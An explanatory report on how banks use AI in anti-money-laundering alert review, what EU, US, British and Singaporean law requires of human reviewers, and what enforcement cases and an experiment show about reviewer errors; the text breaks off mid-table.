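# Human oversight of AI in anti-money-laundering work: does human review catch errors?

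## How are money-laundering alerts made and reviewed, and where does AI come in?

Money laundering means hiding the illegal origin of money. For example, a drug dealer launders cash from sales by depositing it in a car wash's bank account and then withdrawing it as the car wash's profit.

Governments fight money laundering largely through banks, which must monitor their customers' payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Banks handle too many payments for staff to read them all, so software screens them first. When a payment or customer fits a suspicious pattern, the software raises an alert, and a reviewer (usually called an analyst or investigator) decides whether to close or escalate it. Banks now also use artificial intelligence for parts of the reviewer's work, and they rely on the reviewer to catch its mistakes. It is hard to find out how well reviewers do this, because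 banks keep the details of their monitoring secret, partly so that criminals can't exploit them. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, blamed this secrecy for a thin and uneven research literature.

The end product of the work is the suspicious activity report, which in the United States goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Reviewers handle many times that number of alerts, because most alerts don't lead to a report.

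### One alert, from flag to report

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals often split their cash into smaller deposits, which banks call structuring. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of the bank regulators, publishes the manual that US bank examiners use. Its *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives an example of a pattern that a bank's filters can look for, in which a customer deposits $3,000 in cash on ten days out of fifteen, for a total of $30,000. A filter that caught only days with more than $10,000 in cash would miss all ten deposits.

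Such a filter is a rule that raises an alert when total cash over a set number of days exceeds a set amount. FFIEC also describes adaptive systems, which compare customers with their own past or with similar customers and flag departures from the norm. A bank can run the two in sequence. At the European bank where Gerlings and Constantiou did their research, every payment ran through 70 to 100 rules, and a machine-learning model then processed only the alerts from some of the simpler rules. The model could re-sort those alerts, but it never received payments that no rule had flagged.

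A coordinator distributes alerts in batches to first-level reviewers. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) says reviewers can use the rule that fired and its threshold, the surrounding transactions, what the bank knows about the customer, the bank's own policies, and notes on earlier alerts. The reviewer then decides whether to dismiss the alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate. Ten cash deposits in two weeks look ordinary for an ice-cream stall in July but odd for a salaried teacher. An inheritance, a gift or a house sale can also set off an alert. At the European bank, reviewers wrote a comment explaining why they closed each alert.

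An escalated alert goes to a second-level investigation, where a more advanced team can merge several alerts into one case, look through related accounts and search outside sources. The team recommends whether to file a report, and a designated person or a committee decides. Under US rules, the bank must report when it has reason to suspect a crime and the sums are large enough, even if it hasn't confirmed the crime. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on how a bank decides rather than on individual decisions. It also distinguishes flagged activity from suspicious activity, so the 30 days for filing start only once a review has found the activity suspicious. If the bank files, someone has to write a narrative explaining to law enforcement what looked wrong.

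For quality assurance, colleagues inside the firm then re-check a sample of resolved alerts. Auditors and the financial supervisor may also draw their own samples and ask the firm to explain why it closed a particular alert.

### Suspicion and identity

The cash deposits are a case for transaction monitoring, the automated search of payments for patterns that may indicate laundering. Banks also run name screening, in which software compares customers and payment parties with lists of people under sanctions and of politically exposed people (holders of public office and those close to them, whose position makes bribery a risk). A reviewer then decides whether two matching records describe the same person. Dates of birth, passport numbers and nationalities will often settle this, and anyone with the same documents can later check whether the reviewer was right. But two careful reviewers can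 disagree about whether the ten cash deposits were suspicious, because no document settles it, and the bank rarely learns what became of its report.

The weight a study of reviewers deserves depends partly on how it measures errors. Studies of name screening can compare reviewers' decisions with known answers, but studies of transaction monitoring usually rely on a second person's opinion of the first person's decision.

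The search for bad press is a less clear-cut part of name screening, because someone must judge how much an article should worry the bank as well as establish whether it is about the customer. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built a system that searches the web for a named person, reads the documents it retrieves and turns them into a single score. The system could tell sanctioned, watchlisted and politically exposed people from "clean" names taken from academic sources. That is probably easier than sorting the names in a bank's queue, which have already matched something.

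### Where AI enters

According to a Chartis Research survey, over 20% of banks have AI fully in operation in their transaction monitoring, with traditional machine learning among the leading techniques. AI does several different jobs in this monitoring, and the reviewer's work varies greatly depending on which job it does.

The simplest use of AI is scoring. The model at the European bank was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it scored each alert from 1 to 100 for how unusual it was. The bank tried using the scores in two ways. In one, coordinators used them to put the riskiest alerts first, and reviewers could see the scores while they worked. In the other, called auto-closing, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts itself, so reviewers never saw them. Changing one setting can be enough to move from advice to auto-closing. The vendor Sigma360 sells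 a name-screening agent that a bank can configure either to recommend a decision on a match or to close it, according to Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025).

Language models brought AI into the investigation itself. An agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software and act on the results, gathers evidence that a reviewer would otherwise pull from several systems. In *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark of real blockchain incidents, for example, the model receives a case with some initial clues and a time window. It chooses a query, the result goes into a running history, and the model uses that history to choose the next query. When it stops querying, it submits its findings. A poor early choice can therefore influence everything the agent looks at afterwards, and a reviewer who reads only the findings will not see the transfers that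 the agent never looked up.

Language models can also write up the evidence. Torres and colleagues had one draft a rationale for each triage decision, with a citation for every major claim. They then altered a fact in the alert, such as the presence of a high-risk counterparty, and checked whether the recommendation and reasoning changed to match. On synthetic data, the system scored 0.98 for citation validity but 0.62 on F1 for the decision to escalate. F1 combines the share of escalations that were correct with the share of alerts needing escalation that were escalated. A draft with nearly perfect citations can therefore still have the wrong conclusion. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* describes how the consultancy McKinsey measured reports by AI agents and analysts against a checklist and found the agents' reports more complete. But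 a checklist only tests whether a report has all its parts, and a complete report can also have the wrong conclusion.

Some products now cover the whole investigation. The outsourcing company Genpact offers a set of agents that carry out the first-level review from start to finish and recommend the next step, according to The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*. The software firm FIS built an agent on models from the AI company Anthropic that assembles the evidence and makes recommendations. The first bank to deploy it expects to use it for first-level review, second-level investigation and the report's narrative. The agent went on sale to all US banks in October 2026, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). Starling Bank in Britain lets its software decide the most. Its agent receives an alert, investigates, writes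 the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, The Paypers reported.

### Where the person stands

The human reviewer's role varies across these arrangements. Reviewers are closest to the evidence when they investigate the alert themselves and decide with a score in view. In the FIS and Genpact products, AI agents do the investigating, and the reviewer then confirms or rejects a recommendation. The Paypers noted that no case in the FIS system can close without an analyst's explicit confirmation.

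A bank can also let the software decide and have people check afterwards. At the European bank, a dedicated team reviewed the alerts that the model had closed. A bank could instead check only a sample, which would cost less, or check none. Madhu Nadig, whose company Flagright sells investigation agents, said in PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that the agents can either prepare alerts for analysts or investigate and close low-risk alerts on their own.

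The stage at which a person reviews a case limits which mistakes they can catch. Someone who reads the whole file may notice a fact the model never had. Someone who confirms an AI agent's recommendation mostly sees what the agent collected. Someone who checks a sample can catch only the errors in that sample, possibly long after the money has been moved.

Outsiders often cannot tell which place a bank has chosen. Starling has not disclosed how far people review its agent's decisions. Commerzbank's former compliance chief, Hans-Georg Beyer, said in McKinsey's report that "all judgments remain with our team". From this we know who answers for the decisions, but we don't have the number we would want, which is how often the team disagrees with the machine.

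### How few alerts prove suspicious

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group of large American banks, surveyed nineteen of its members. *Getting to Effectiveness* puts their 2017 total at about 16 million alerts and over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about four reports per 100 alerts. This ratio could understate or overstate the share of alerts that lead to a report, because several alerts can end up in one report and some reports begin with a bank clerk's hunch or a police inquiry rather than an alert.

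The share of alerts that end in a report also varies widely by line of business. EY (2018) surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East, India and Africa and found that the share was 14% in retail banking, 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in financial markets. FIS quotes a more recent figure from the research firm Datos Insights (2023), that 90% to 95% of alerts across the industry are false alarms.

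An opinion article in American Banker reports that 8.9% of alerts at mid-size American banks warranted investigation and 2.8% remained suspicious afterwards. It credits a "recent" member survey by the Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America, but doesn't give the survey's year, method or number of banks. The article is about payment fraud, so the alerts may not have concerned money laundering. The coalition's own evidence from the period is less precise. In *Testimony of Daniel H. Bley*, Bley (2017) told the US House of Representatives on behalf of the coalition's 83 banks that an estimated 90% or more of their monitoring alerts were false. That agrees with the 8.9%, but neither of the article's figures appears in the testimony. Both figures are plausible, but their date is uncertain and they are not reliable to a decimal place.

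For name screening, the Bank Policy Institute reported a median true-match rate against sanctions lists of 0.00004%, or four in ten million. This appears to be a share of everything the banks screened rather than of the alerts. If so, it can't be compared with the other figures.

All the figures for transaction monitoring are based on what reviewers concluded, so if reviewers close an alert that deserved a report, it is counted as a false alarm. The base rate is the share of alerts that are reportable, meaning that a careful investigation with all the available information would escalate them. No bank can calculate this share from its filing numbers.

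### Two errors and an invented queue

A reviewer can close an alert that should be reported (a wrong closure) or escalate one that has an innocent explanation (a wrong escalation). A wrong escalation creates more work and may lead to a needless report about an innocent customer, but colleagues at later stages have a chance to catch it. A wrong closure usually goes unnoticed. Deloitte's *The State of Financial Crime Model Risk Management* makes the same point about monitoring models that miss suspicious activity. Unlike missed fraud, missed laundering has no victim who complains to the bank.

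Suppose a bank gets 100,000 alerts a year, of which 3,000 are reportable, a base rate of 3%. Its reviewers escalate 80% of the reportable alerts (their detection rate) and wrongly escalate 5% of the innocent ones.

| | Reportable | Innocent | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 2,400 | 4,850 | 7,250 |
| Closed | 600 | 92,150 | 92,750 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The reviewers find 2,400 reportable alerts and miss 600. Only a third of what they escalate is reportable, even though they are right about 95% of the innocent alerts, simply because there are so many innocent ones. (In the mid-size bank figures the proportion is about the same, 2.8 out of 8.9.)

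Once an AI makes recommendations, the detection rate no longer shows what the reviewer contributes. Suppose the AI recommends escalating 2,700 of the 3,000 reportable alerts and closing the other 300. A reviewer who always agrees now has a detection rate of 90%, better than before, but a correction rate of zero. The correction rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the reviewer reverses. If the reviewer escalated 60 of those 300 alerts, the correction rate on them would be 20%. A full count would also include the innocent alerts that the AI recommended escalating.

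Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure of whether review works, though people tend to ask for it first. In the table, reviewers are right about 2,400 plus 92,150 of 100,000 alerts, or about 94.6%. A bank that closed every alert unread would be right about all 97,000 innocent ones and score 97%, while finding no laundering. With a base rate of p, the reviewers' accuracy is 0.80p + 0.95(1 − p) and the accuracy of closing everything is 1 − p, so the reviewers score higher only if p is above roughly 5.9%. If the true base rate is close to the four reports per 100 alerts at the nineteen large banks, closing every alert would be more accurate than reviewing them.

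## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Lawmakers have mostly required a person to be involved in decisions that could hurt a customer, such as refusing an account. Closing an alert hurts no customer, and the EU, the United States, Britain and Singapore all give banks much more freedom to do it without a person.

### The EU's list of decisions that need a person

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) imposes a single set of anti-money-laundering rules directly on banks and other businesses exposed to money laundering, because member states had applied the earlier directives unevenly. It applies from 10 July 2027, according to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. Dutch judges had already allowed banks to use AI in risk monitoring, in a 2022 dispute between the online bank Bunq and the Dutch central bank. But Roussos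 and Hajduk's *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT* (2025) calls Article 76(5) of the new regulation the first specific legal provision on banks' use of AI against money laundering.

Paragraph 5 of *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (European Union, 2024) lets firms adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI, under three conditions. The system may process only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who customers are and what they do. The customer may ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where a suspicious activity report is involved. And some decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate:

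- starting, refusing or keeping a customer relationship
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, which is a one-off deal with someone who isn't a regular customer
- increasing or decreasing the due diligence on a customer

The list does not include closing or escalating an alert. If an AI model closes the alert on the customer who deposited $3,000 in cash on ten days out of fifteen, the customer keeps the account on the same terms, so on a plain reading no person has to review the closure. If the model escalates the alert and the bank then wants to ask more questions or end the relationship, a person has to intervene. The article therefore protects innocent customers from the consequences of a wrong escalation but does not guard against wrong closures.

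A decision to keep a customer requires human intervention, but it seems strained to me to count closing an alert as one. The bank does, in a sense, keep the customer, but nobody closing one alert is deciding about the relationship, and this reading would require a person for every routine closure. A lawyer would have a better argument from the fact that monitoring is itself one of the regulation's due diligence measures. If a bank uses a run of closed alerts to lower a customer's risk rating, and then monitors that customer less, it has decreased due diligence and a person must intervene. This argument still covers only the later decision to relax the checks, after the alerts have been closed.

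-----

### How AMLA treats automatic closing

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) released draft guidelines with its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026). Under the draft, firms could close alerts automatically only if automated analysis showed nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material sign of risk, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026, according to Abbott Pugh's *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (2026), and their wording on closing alerts may differ.

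AMLA's draft thus accepted that software may close alerts without human review. Its condition would stop a bank from closing alerts just because reviewers are busy. A bank that auto-closes its lowest-scoring alerts might also have difficulty meeting the condition, because an alert can look less unusual than others and still have something unusual in it. But the condition can't stop a mistaken model from wrongly closing an alert, because when a model misses laundering, its analysis shows nothing suspicious and the condition is met.

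The draft also told firms to test their monitoring regularly, using sources such as past escalations and suspicious activity reports. Those records cover only the alerts that somebody escalated, so a bank that learned from them alone would miss the alerts it had wrongly closed.

Respondents criticised the draft from opposite sides. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, objected that the draft's section on automated processes never required human intervention to be meaningful, although the regulation uses that word. The group doubts that people can judge such systems' outputs at all, and it wants AMLA to treat automated crime detection as prohibited. The payments industry worried about how much a firm must know about software it buys. According to the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the draft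 required firms to get enough information from vendors to oversee, explain and challenge a tool, but didn't define "sufficient information". The association proposed that a firm should understand a tool's role, assumptions and limits, but shouldn't need its source code or training data.

That dispute affects what a reviewer can do. A reviewer who knows only the model's recommendation has little basis for challenging it, but one who also knows that the model has no data on cash deposits at other banks can look for them.

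A firm that buys the software remains responsible under AMLA's separate draft on outsourcing, from November 2026, as Arthur Cox's *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026) explains. The draft distinguishes outsourcing, where a provider performs the firm's function, from tools that support a function the firm performs itself. An AI agent that investigates an alert and recommends a decision could count as either, depending on how much the reviewer still does.

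### When a person merely adopts a score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them similarly strongly. One exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 76(5) of the new regulation appears to authorise such decisions, and Nonnemann describes the regulation as a supplement to the GDPR.

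Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice rejected one version of this argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

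The ruling applies most clearly to a money-laundering score when a vendor calculates it and the bank drops customers largely because of it. When the bank uses its own model, no second company is involved, and the question is whether the reviewer had real influence over the decision. European data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they don't accept a token review.

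It is hard to tell from the number of disagreements whether a reviewer has real influence over decisions or only a token role. If a model is right about 98 of every 100 alerts, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98 times, only two fewer than a reviewer who approves everything. To assess a reviewer who disagreed twice, a court would need to know whether those were the two alerts the model got wrong.

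Article 22 also does little about wrong closures. Closing an alert has no legal effect on the customer, who is unlikely to complain about it. The article also protects only individuals, so a shell company can't invoke it.

### The AI Act's warning about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

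The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems probably don't apply to a bank's alert systems. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, doesn't include transaction monitoring by banks. Its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and its entries on law enforcement cover systems used by or for the authorities. A bank could still come under these rules if it used the same model to decide who gets a loan. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

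Article 14 is still the clearest attempt in law to deal with reviewers who defer to the software, so its weaknesses matter to anyone who would copy it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it puts the duty on the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. Automation bias depends partly on the software's design, which the provider controls, but also on workload, training, tiredness and whether people answer for their decisions, which are mostly up to the company using the software. Article 26 requires that company to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the duty into it.

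They also fear that providers will treat awareness as a matter of giving notice. A provider could add a line to the manual about over-reliance and consider the job done. Laux and Ruschemeier would instead read Article 14 as demanding measures that actually make the bias less likely. (Experiments on whether reviewers follow wrong advice come later.)

A warning that does work could make reviewers distrust good advice. In the invented queue of 100,000 alerts, the AI recommended closing 300 reportable ones, and reviewers closed 92,150 innocent ones. If a warning led them to escalate just 1% of those innocent alerts, they would add about 920 wrong escalations. Even if the warning also helped them catch all 300 of the AI's misses, they would wrongly escalate about three innocent alerts for every extra reportable one. A bank might accept that trade-off, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that overcorrection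 harms both the company and the people affected by its decisions.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. An attentive reviewer can be wrong too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. A reviewer who confirms a long file in eight seconds, for example, has probably not read it. Banks' case systems could supply the time stamps, but an expert would also need to know the right answer, which is seldom available in transaction monitoring.

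### The United States, Britain and Singapore

Outside the EU, the law relies even more on making the bank answer for its results.

| | Closing an alert | Reporting a suspicion | Refusing or dropping a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from July 2027 | The bank answers for the result | The compliance officer is responsible | A person must intervene |
| United States | The bank answers for the result | The bank answers for the result | The bank answers for the result |
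| Britain | The bank answers for the result | A named officer must decide on internal reports | An individual can demand human intervention if the decision was automated |
| Singapore | The bank answers for the result | The bank answers for the result | The bank answers for the result |

American law requires each bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. None of these four parts requires a person to decide on each alert. FinCEN proposed a new rule for these programmes in 2026, but it can't remove the four parts because a statute requires them. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified that banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves work on innocent customers, but it can leave a later checker with no record of the reasons for the decision.

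US regulators have also treated human judgement as a control on the model itself. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, they asked for "effective challenge" from informed people who are independent enough to criticise a model and influential enough to get it changed. These people may find that a model handles cash businesses badly, but they don't check its individual closures, so their work does not replace the reviewer's.

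Britain comes closest to requiring a human decision. Under its Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a firm appoints an individual as nominated officer, and staff report their suspicions to that officer. The officer must consider each report in light of the information the firm has and decide whether there are grounds for suspicion. However, an alert that software closes doesn't become an internal report, so the officer never sees it. Starling's agent can therefore decide alerts without replacing the officer, whose judgement the regulations require.

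Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a significant decision about an individual as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The individual can then contest the decision and obtain human intervention after it is made, whereas Article 76(5) requires human intervention as part of the decision.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) requires banks to have a single point to which staff refer suspicious transactions. In certain situations, such as when a customer won't provide information, banks must also record why they did or didn't consider the case suspicious. In November 2025, MAS proposed AI risk guidelines under which firms should match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk of each use. A bank could satisfy this by having a person review every alert or, for a low-risk use, with much less oversight.

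### What the rules assume about reviewers

Article 76(5) treats human intervention as a way to ensure accuracy, which assumes that a reviewer can recognise a wrong recommendation from the material on the screen and will then reverse it. European privacy law also assumes that someone with the authority and competence to change a decision will do so when needed. Article 14 of the AI Act accounts for automation bias, but it still assumes that people who know about the bias can resist it.

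The British rules rely on the right cases reaching the nominated officer, which depends on the people or software that closed the other alerts. Where the law only holds the bank responsible for the result, as in the United States, it relies on the bank or its supervisor to notice when reviewers fail. Supervisors have sometimes noticed, and have penalised banks for wrongly closed alerts. But none of these rules sets a minimum detection or correction rate for reviewers.

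## How often do reviewers get alerts wrong without AI advice?

There is no reliable industry-wide figure for how often bank reviewers are wrong. For transaction monitoring, the closest comes from the British online bank Monzo, where an outside expert re-read 30 cases that reviewers had not escalated and thought eight could have been taken further. For name screening, sanctions authorities have published detailed accounts of individual mistakes, which are better evidence of how reviewers go wrong than of how often. As far as the published accounts show, none of these reviewers had an AI recommendation, so their errors are a baseline for judging what AI changes.

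### Thirty cases at Monzo

The *Final Notice* (2025) that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued to Monzo covers how the bank's staff handled alerts between October 2018 and August 2020. The FCA, which supervises British banks' defences against financial crime, fined Monzo £21.1 million in July 2025, mainly for accepting customers the bank knew too little about and for opening accounts in breach of a restriction on high-risk customers.

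Monzo was growing fast and did not collect new customers' occupation, the purpose of the account or the source of their money, so its reviewers had little to judge a run of cash deposits against. The monitoring system didn't record which payments had set off an alert, so reviewers had to work that out themselves. Outside reviewers Monzo hired in late 2019 found no written procedure for investigating alerts, and found inexperienced or poorly trained staff doing key monitoring work with little quality assurance of their reasoning.

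Reviewers could close an alert as a true positive, a false positive or "undecided", which meant they saw something unusual but couldn't put a clear suspicion into words. In the first half of 2019, 45% of alerts were labelled undecided. Reviewers escalated some of these anyway, but the FCA thought that closing the others made it more likely that laundering would go unreported. So many undecided alerts make an error rate hard to define, because a reviewer who closes one on a launderer hasn't judged the customer innocent, but the laundering still goes unreported.

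In August 2020 the FCA ordered Monzo to appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert who examines a firm and reports on it. The expert took 30 cases that reviewers had not escalated further. Twenty were automatic alerts, and ten had begun with a referral by staff or some other investigation. The expert disagreed with the outcome of 14:

- In eight, the reviewer had not considered the case adequately and could have closed it as a true positive and escalated it.
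- In five, the reviewer had chosen "undecided" but could have reached a firm answer either way.
- The FCA did not explain the remaining one.

The expert also found that in seven of the 20 automatic alerts, the reviewer had never dealt with the payments that triggered the alert. This is the most solid finding, because checking whether a file discusses a payment depends less on anyone's idea of what is suspicious.

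Eight out of 30 is 27%, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 44%. That range assumes the expert drew the cases at random, and the FCA did not describe how the expert chose them. If the expert picked files that looked doubtful, the true share for all of Monzo's closed alerts could be well below 14%.

The 27% is the share of Monzo's closures that the expert would have escalated, not the share of laundering that Monzo missed. The two can be very different. In the invented queue of 100,000 alerts, reviewers missed 20% of the reportable ones, yet only 600 of their 92,750 closures, or 0.6%, were wrong. Calculating Monzo's detection rate would also require the number of reportable alerts that its reviewers did escalate, which the FCA did not give.

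27% looks too high as an estimate for the whole queue. It would mean that roughly a quarter of Monzo's closed alerts deserved escalation, whereas the large American banks filed about four reports per 100 alerts. Monzo's queue may have been unusually bad, since outside data suggested that it received a larger share of reported fraud payments than it held of current accounts. But it seems more likely that the 30 cases were riskier than average, or that the expert escalated more readily than banks usually do. The FCA also said only that the eight "could have been" escalated, which is weaker than finding that they should have been.

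The re-check is still strong evidence that reviewers at Monzo closed alerts without doing the basic work, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating an error rate, at Monzo or elsewhere.

### Three customers on sanctions lists

Three penalties for mistakes in name screening give enough detail to follow the error from the first alert to its discovery.

The first, described by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC, 2021), concerns TD Bank in the United States. OFAC had put a US resident on its sanctions list in 2013 under rules aimed at drug traffickers. In February 2016 that person opened two joint accounts at a branch near Miami, and the bank's software raised an alert the next day. The first name, last name and date of birth matched, but the bank's file lacked the listed middle name. The reviewer dismissed the alert, citing "no match on full name DOB and geographical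 location", although the date of birth did match.

TD Bank's procedure was to escalate any alert in which the first name, the last name and one other detail matched, so the reviewer didn't need to settle who the customer was. Over the next four years the software raised four more high-confidence alerts on the same customer, and reviewers dismissed three of them for similar reasons. A reviewer recognised the match only in February 2020, and the bank blocked the accounts. Its fraud unit, which didn't know why they were blocked, then reopened one by crediting it. The bank noticed a few days later and closed it again.

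If each reviewer had an independent 80% chance of catching the match, four misses in a row would happen about once in 625 times. The reviewers' similar reasons suggest that their errors were not independent and that they shared a wrong idea of what counts as a match. TD Bank's remedy fits that explanation, since it gave reviewers more specific standards and examples for middle names, spelling variations and dates of birth. Five alerts on one customer can therefore be much less likely to catch an error than five independent reviews would be.

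An American Express analyst closed an alert on a sanctioned person even though the name, date of birth and Venezuelan national identity number all matched (OFAC, 2022). The person held a supplementary card on somebody else's account. OFAC added the person to its sanctions list on 7 May 2018, and the company's software raised a high-confidence alert a few days later. The analyst closed it without the second-level review that company procedure required for every high-confidence alert.

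On 26 June a different analyst, who was investigating a separate alert about media coverage, noticed the connection and escalated it. The next day American Express ordered all cards on the account suspended. But the employee who entered the suspension didn't note that it concerned sanctions, so when the account holder phoned on 28 June, a customer service worker lifted it. The anti-money-laundering team spotted this a day later and had the account suspended again, but with the wrong code. Seven more transactions went through after the first suspension ended, and American Express closed the account on 6 July. The account had been used for 214 transactions worth $155,189 since the listing.

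The rule requiring two people to review a strong match was sensible, but the first reviewer could close the alert alone. American Express later automated the check that a second review had happened, and arranged for compliance managers to be told about any high-confidence alert closed without one.

In the third case, the software failed before the reviewer did. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 for an account opened in February 2023 at Halifax, one of its brands. The customer was a former Russian politician with British nationality, according to K&L Gates' *OFSI Fines the Bank of Scotland for Sanctions Breach* (2026), and had been under British sanctions since 2020. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) sets out what followed:

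- **6 February:** The customer opened the account with a British passport. It lacked the middle name on the UK sanctions list and spelled the other names slightly differently, in ways that are common when people transliterate Russian. The sanctions software raised no alert.
- **7 February:** The bank's separate screening for politically exposed people did raise an alert, because the commercial list behind it contained the passport's spelling.
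- **20 February:** A review of that alert began. A manual search for press coverage established that the customer was a sanctioned person. But the bank's staff concluded that both Britain and the EU had since removed the customer from their lists, when only the EU had.
- **24 February:** The bank identified the customer properly while investigating a related account, and restricted the account.

The account received £76,000, £75,000 of it between 20 and 24 February, so reading the list correctly on the 20th could have stopped most of the money.

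This case illustrates both the value and the weakness of human review. A manual search found what the software had missed, but a person then misread the finding and dismissed it. At the time, staff had no explicit instruction to pass every possible sanctions link to a specialist team. OFSI's later advice to firms, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), says "Automation is not a safety net" and recommends that front-line teams know when to escalate, whom to contact and how. At both TD Bank and Bank of Scotland, staff erred by settling a question that someone better placed could have answered.

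People eventually caught all three mistakes, after four years at TD Bank, about six weeks at American Express and four days at Bank of Scotland. At TD Bank, a reviewer handling the same sort of alert made the correction. At the other two, staff came across the customer while working on something else, and neither OFAC nor OFSI credited a quality assurance check of closed alerts. How long the error lasted therefore depended largely on whether something else about the customer happened to attract attention.

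### Why penalties don't give an error rate

OFAC and OFSI publish cases in which something went wrong, but not how many matches the same bank handled properly, so a bank's overall detection rate can't be calculated from them. TD Bank's reviewers dismissed four of the five alerts on this customer. Their overall detection rate would be 99.6% if they correctly escalated 1,000 other true matches in those years, but 60% if they escalated only five others.

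Enforcement cases make the typical bank look worse than it is, but they also leave out an unknown number of errors. A wrong closure can lead to a penalty only if someone discovers it, and TD Bank and Bank of Scotland both reported themselves. The expert's review of Monzo may not represent the typical bank either, because the FCA ordered the review out of existing concern about Monzo.

Inspections that start from a topic rather than a known breach are less affected by this. In 2021 MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, inspected name screening at selected small and mid-sized firms, as Plenitude's *New Paper on FIs Name Screening Approach Outlined by MAS* reports, and it published its findings in April 2022. MAS found that some firms lacked adequate criteria for assessing alerts and dismissed them without an adequate basis, according to Ripjar's *Singapore AML Update* (2022). Some dismissed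 alerts in bulk without addressing the specific concern each one raised. Others gave generic reasons, much like the TD Bank reviewer's note.

MAS also objected to specific shortcuts. Some firms ignored bad press if it came from a local or regional news source, though a local paper may be the only one to cover a provincial bribery trial. Some judged an article's relevance only by its age. FinTech Global reports that MAS's list of common mistakes also included dismissing an alert because the passport numbers differed or because of a P.O. box address. Passport numbers are weak evidence of a mismatch because they usually change on renewal and someone with two nationalities can have two passports, and a P.O. box gives little indication of where someone lives.

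These shortcuts matter more than a single careless decision because a reviewer who follows one will make the same mistake on every alert of that type. According to Ripjar, MAS was concerned enough about losing true matches to recommend that two people verify alerts and that firms re-check dismissals. Waystone's *MAS paper on strengthening AML/CFT name screening practices* attributes true hits "being erroneously dismissed" to weak oversight by senior managers. Neither account gives the number of wrong dismissals, and some firms kept such poor records that a later checker would have struggled to count them.

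### Would another reviewer have decided differently?

The evidence of error at Monzo was that one expert disagreed with the original reviewers. That evidence is weaker if competent reviewers often disagree with each other. No published study seems to have had bank reviewers independently decide the same real alerts, but an experiment with written case descriptions is fairly close to this.

*The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) tested 80 bank employees who worked against money laundering, with an average of 6.7 years' experience, and 75 postgraduate business students with none. Participants read 12 short case descriptions based on real prosecutions, six of which had ended in a conviction for money laundering. For each case, they answered yes or no to whether it contained suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, and rated their confidence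 from 50% to 100%.

The bank staff were right in 481 of 960 answers, or 50.1%. The students scored 51.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results for the separate cases are worse for the staff than the overall score suggests:

| Bank staff's answers | Six cases with a conviction | Six cases without |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 66% | 66% |
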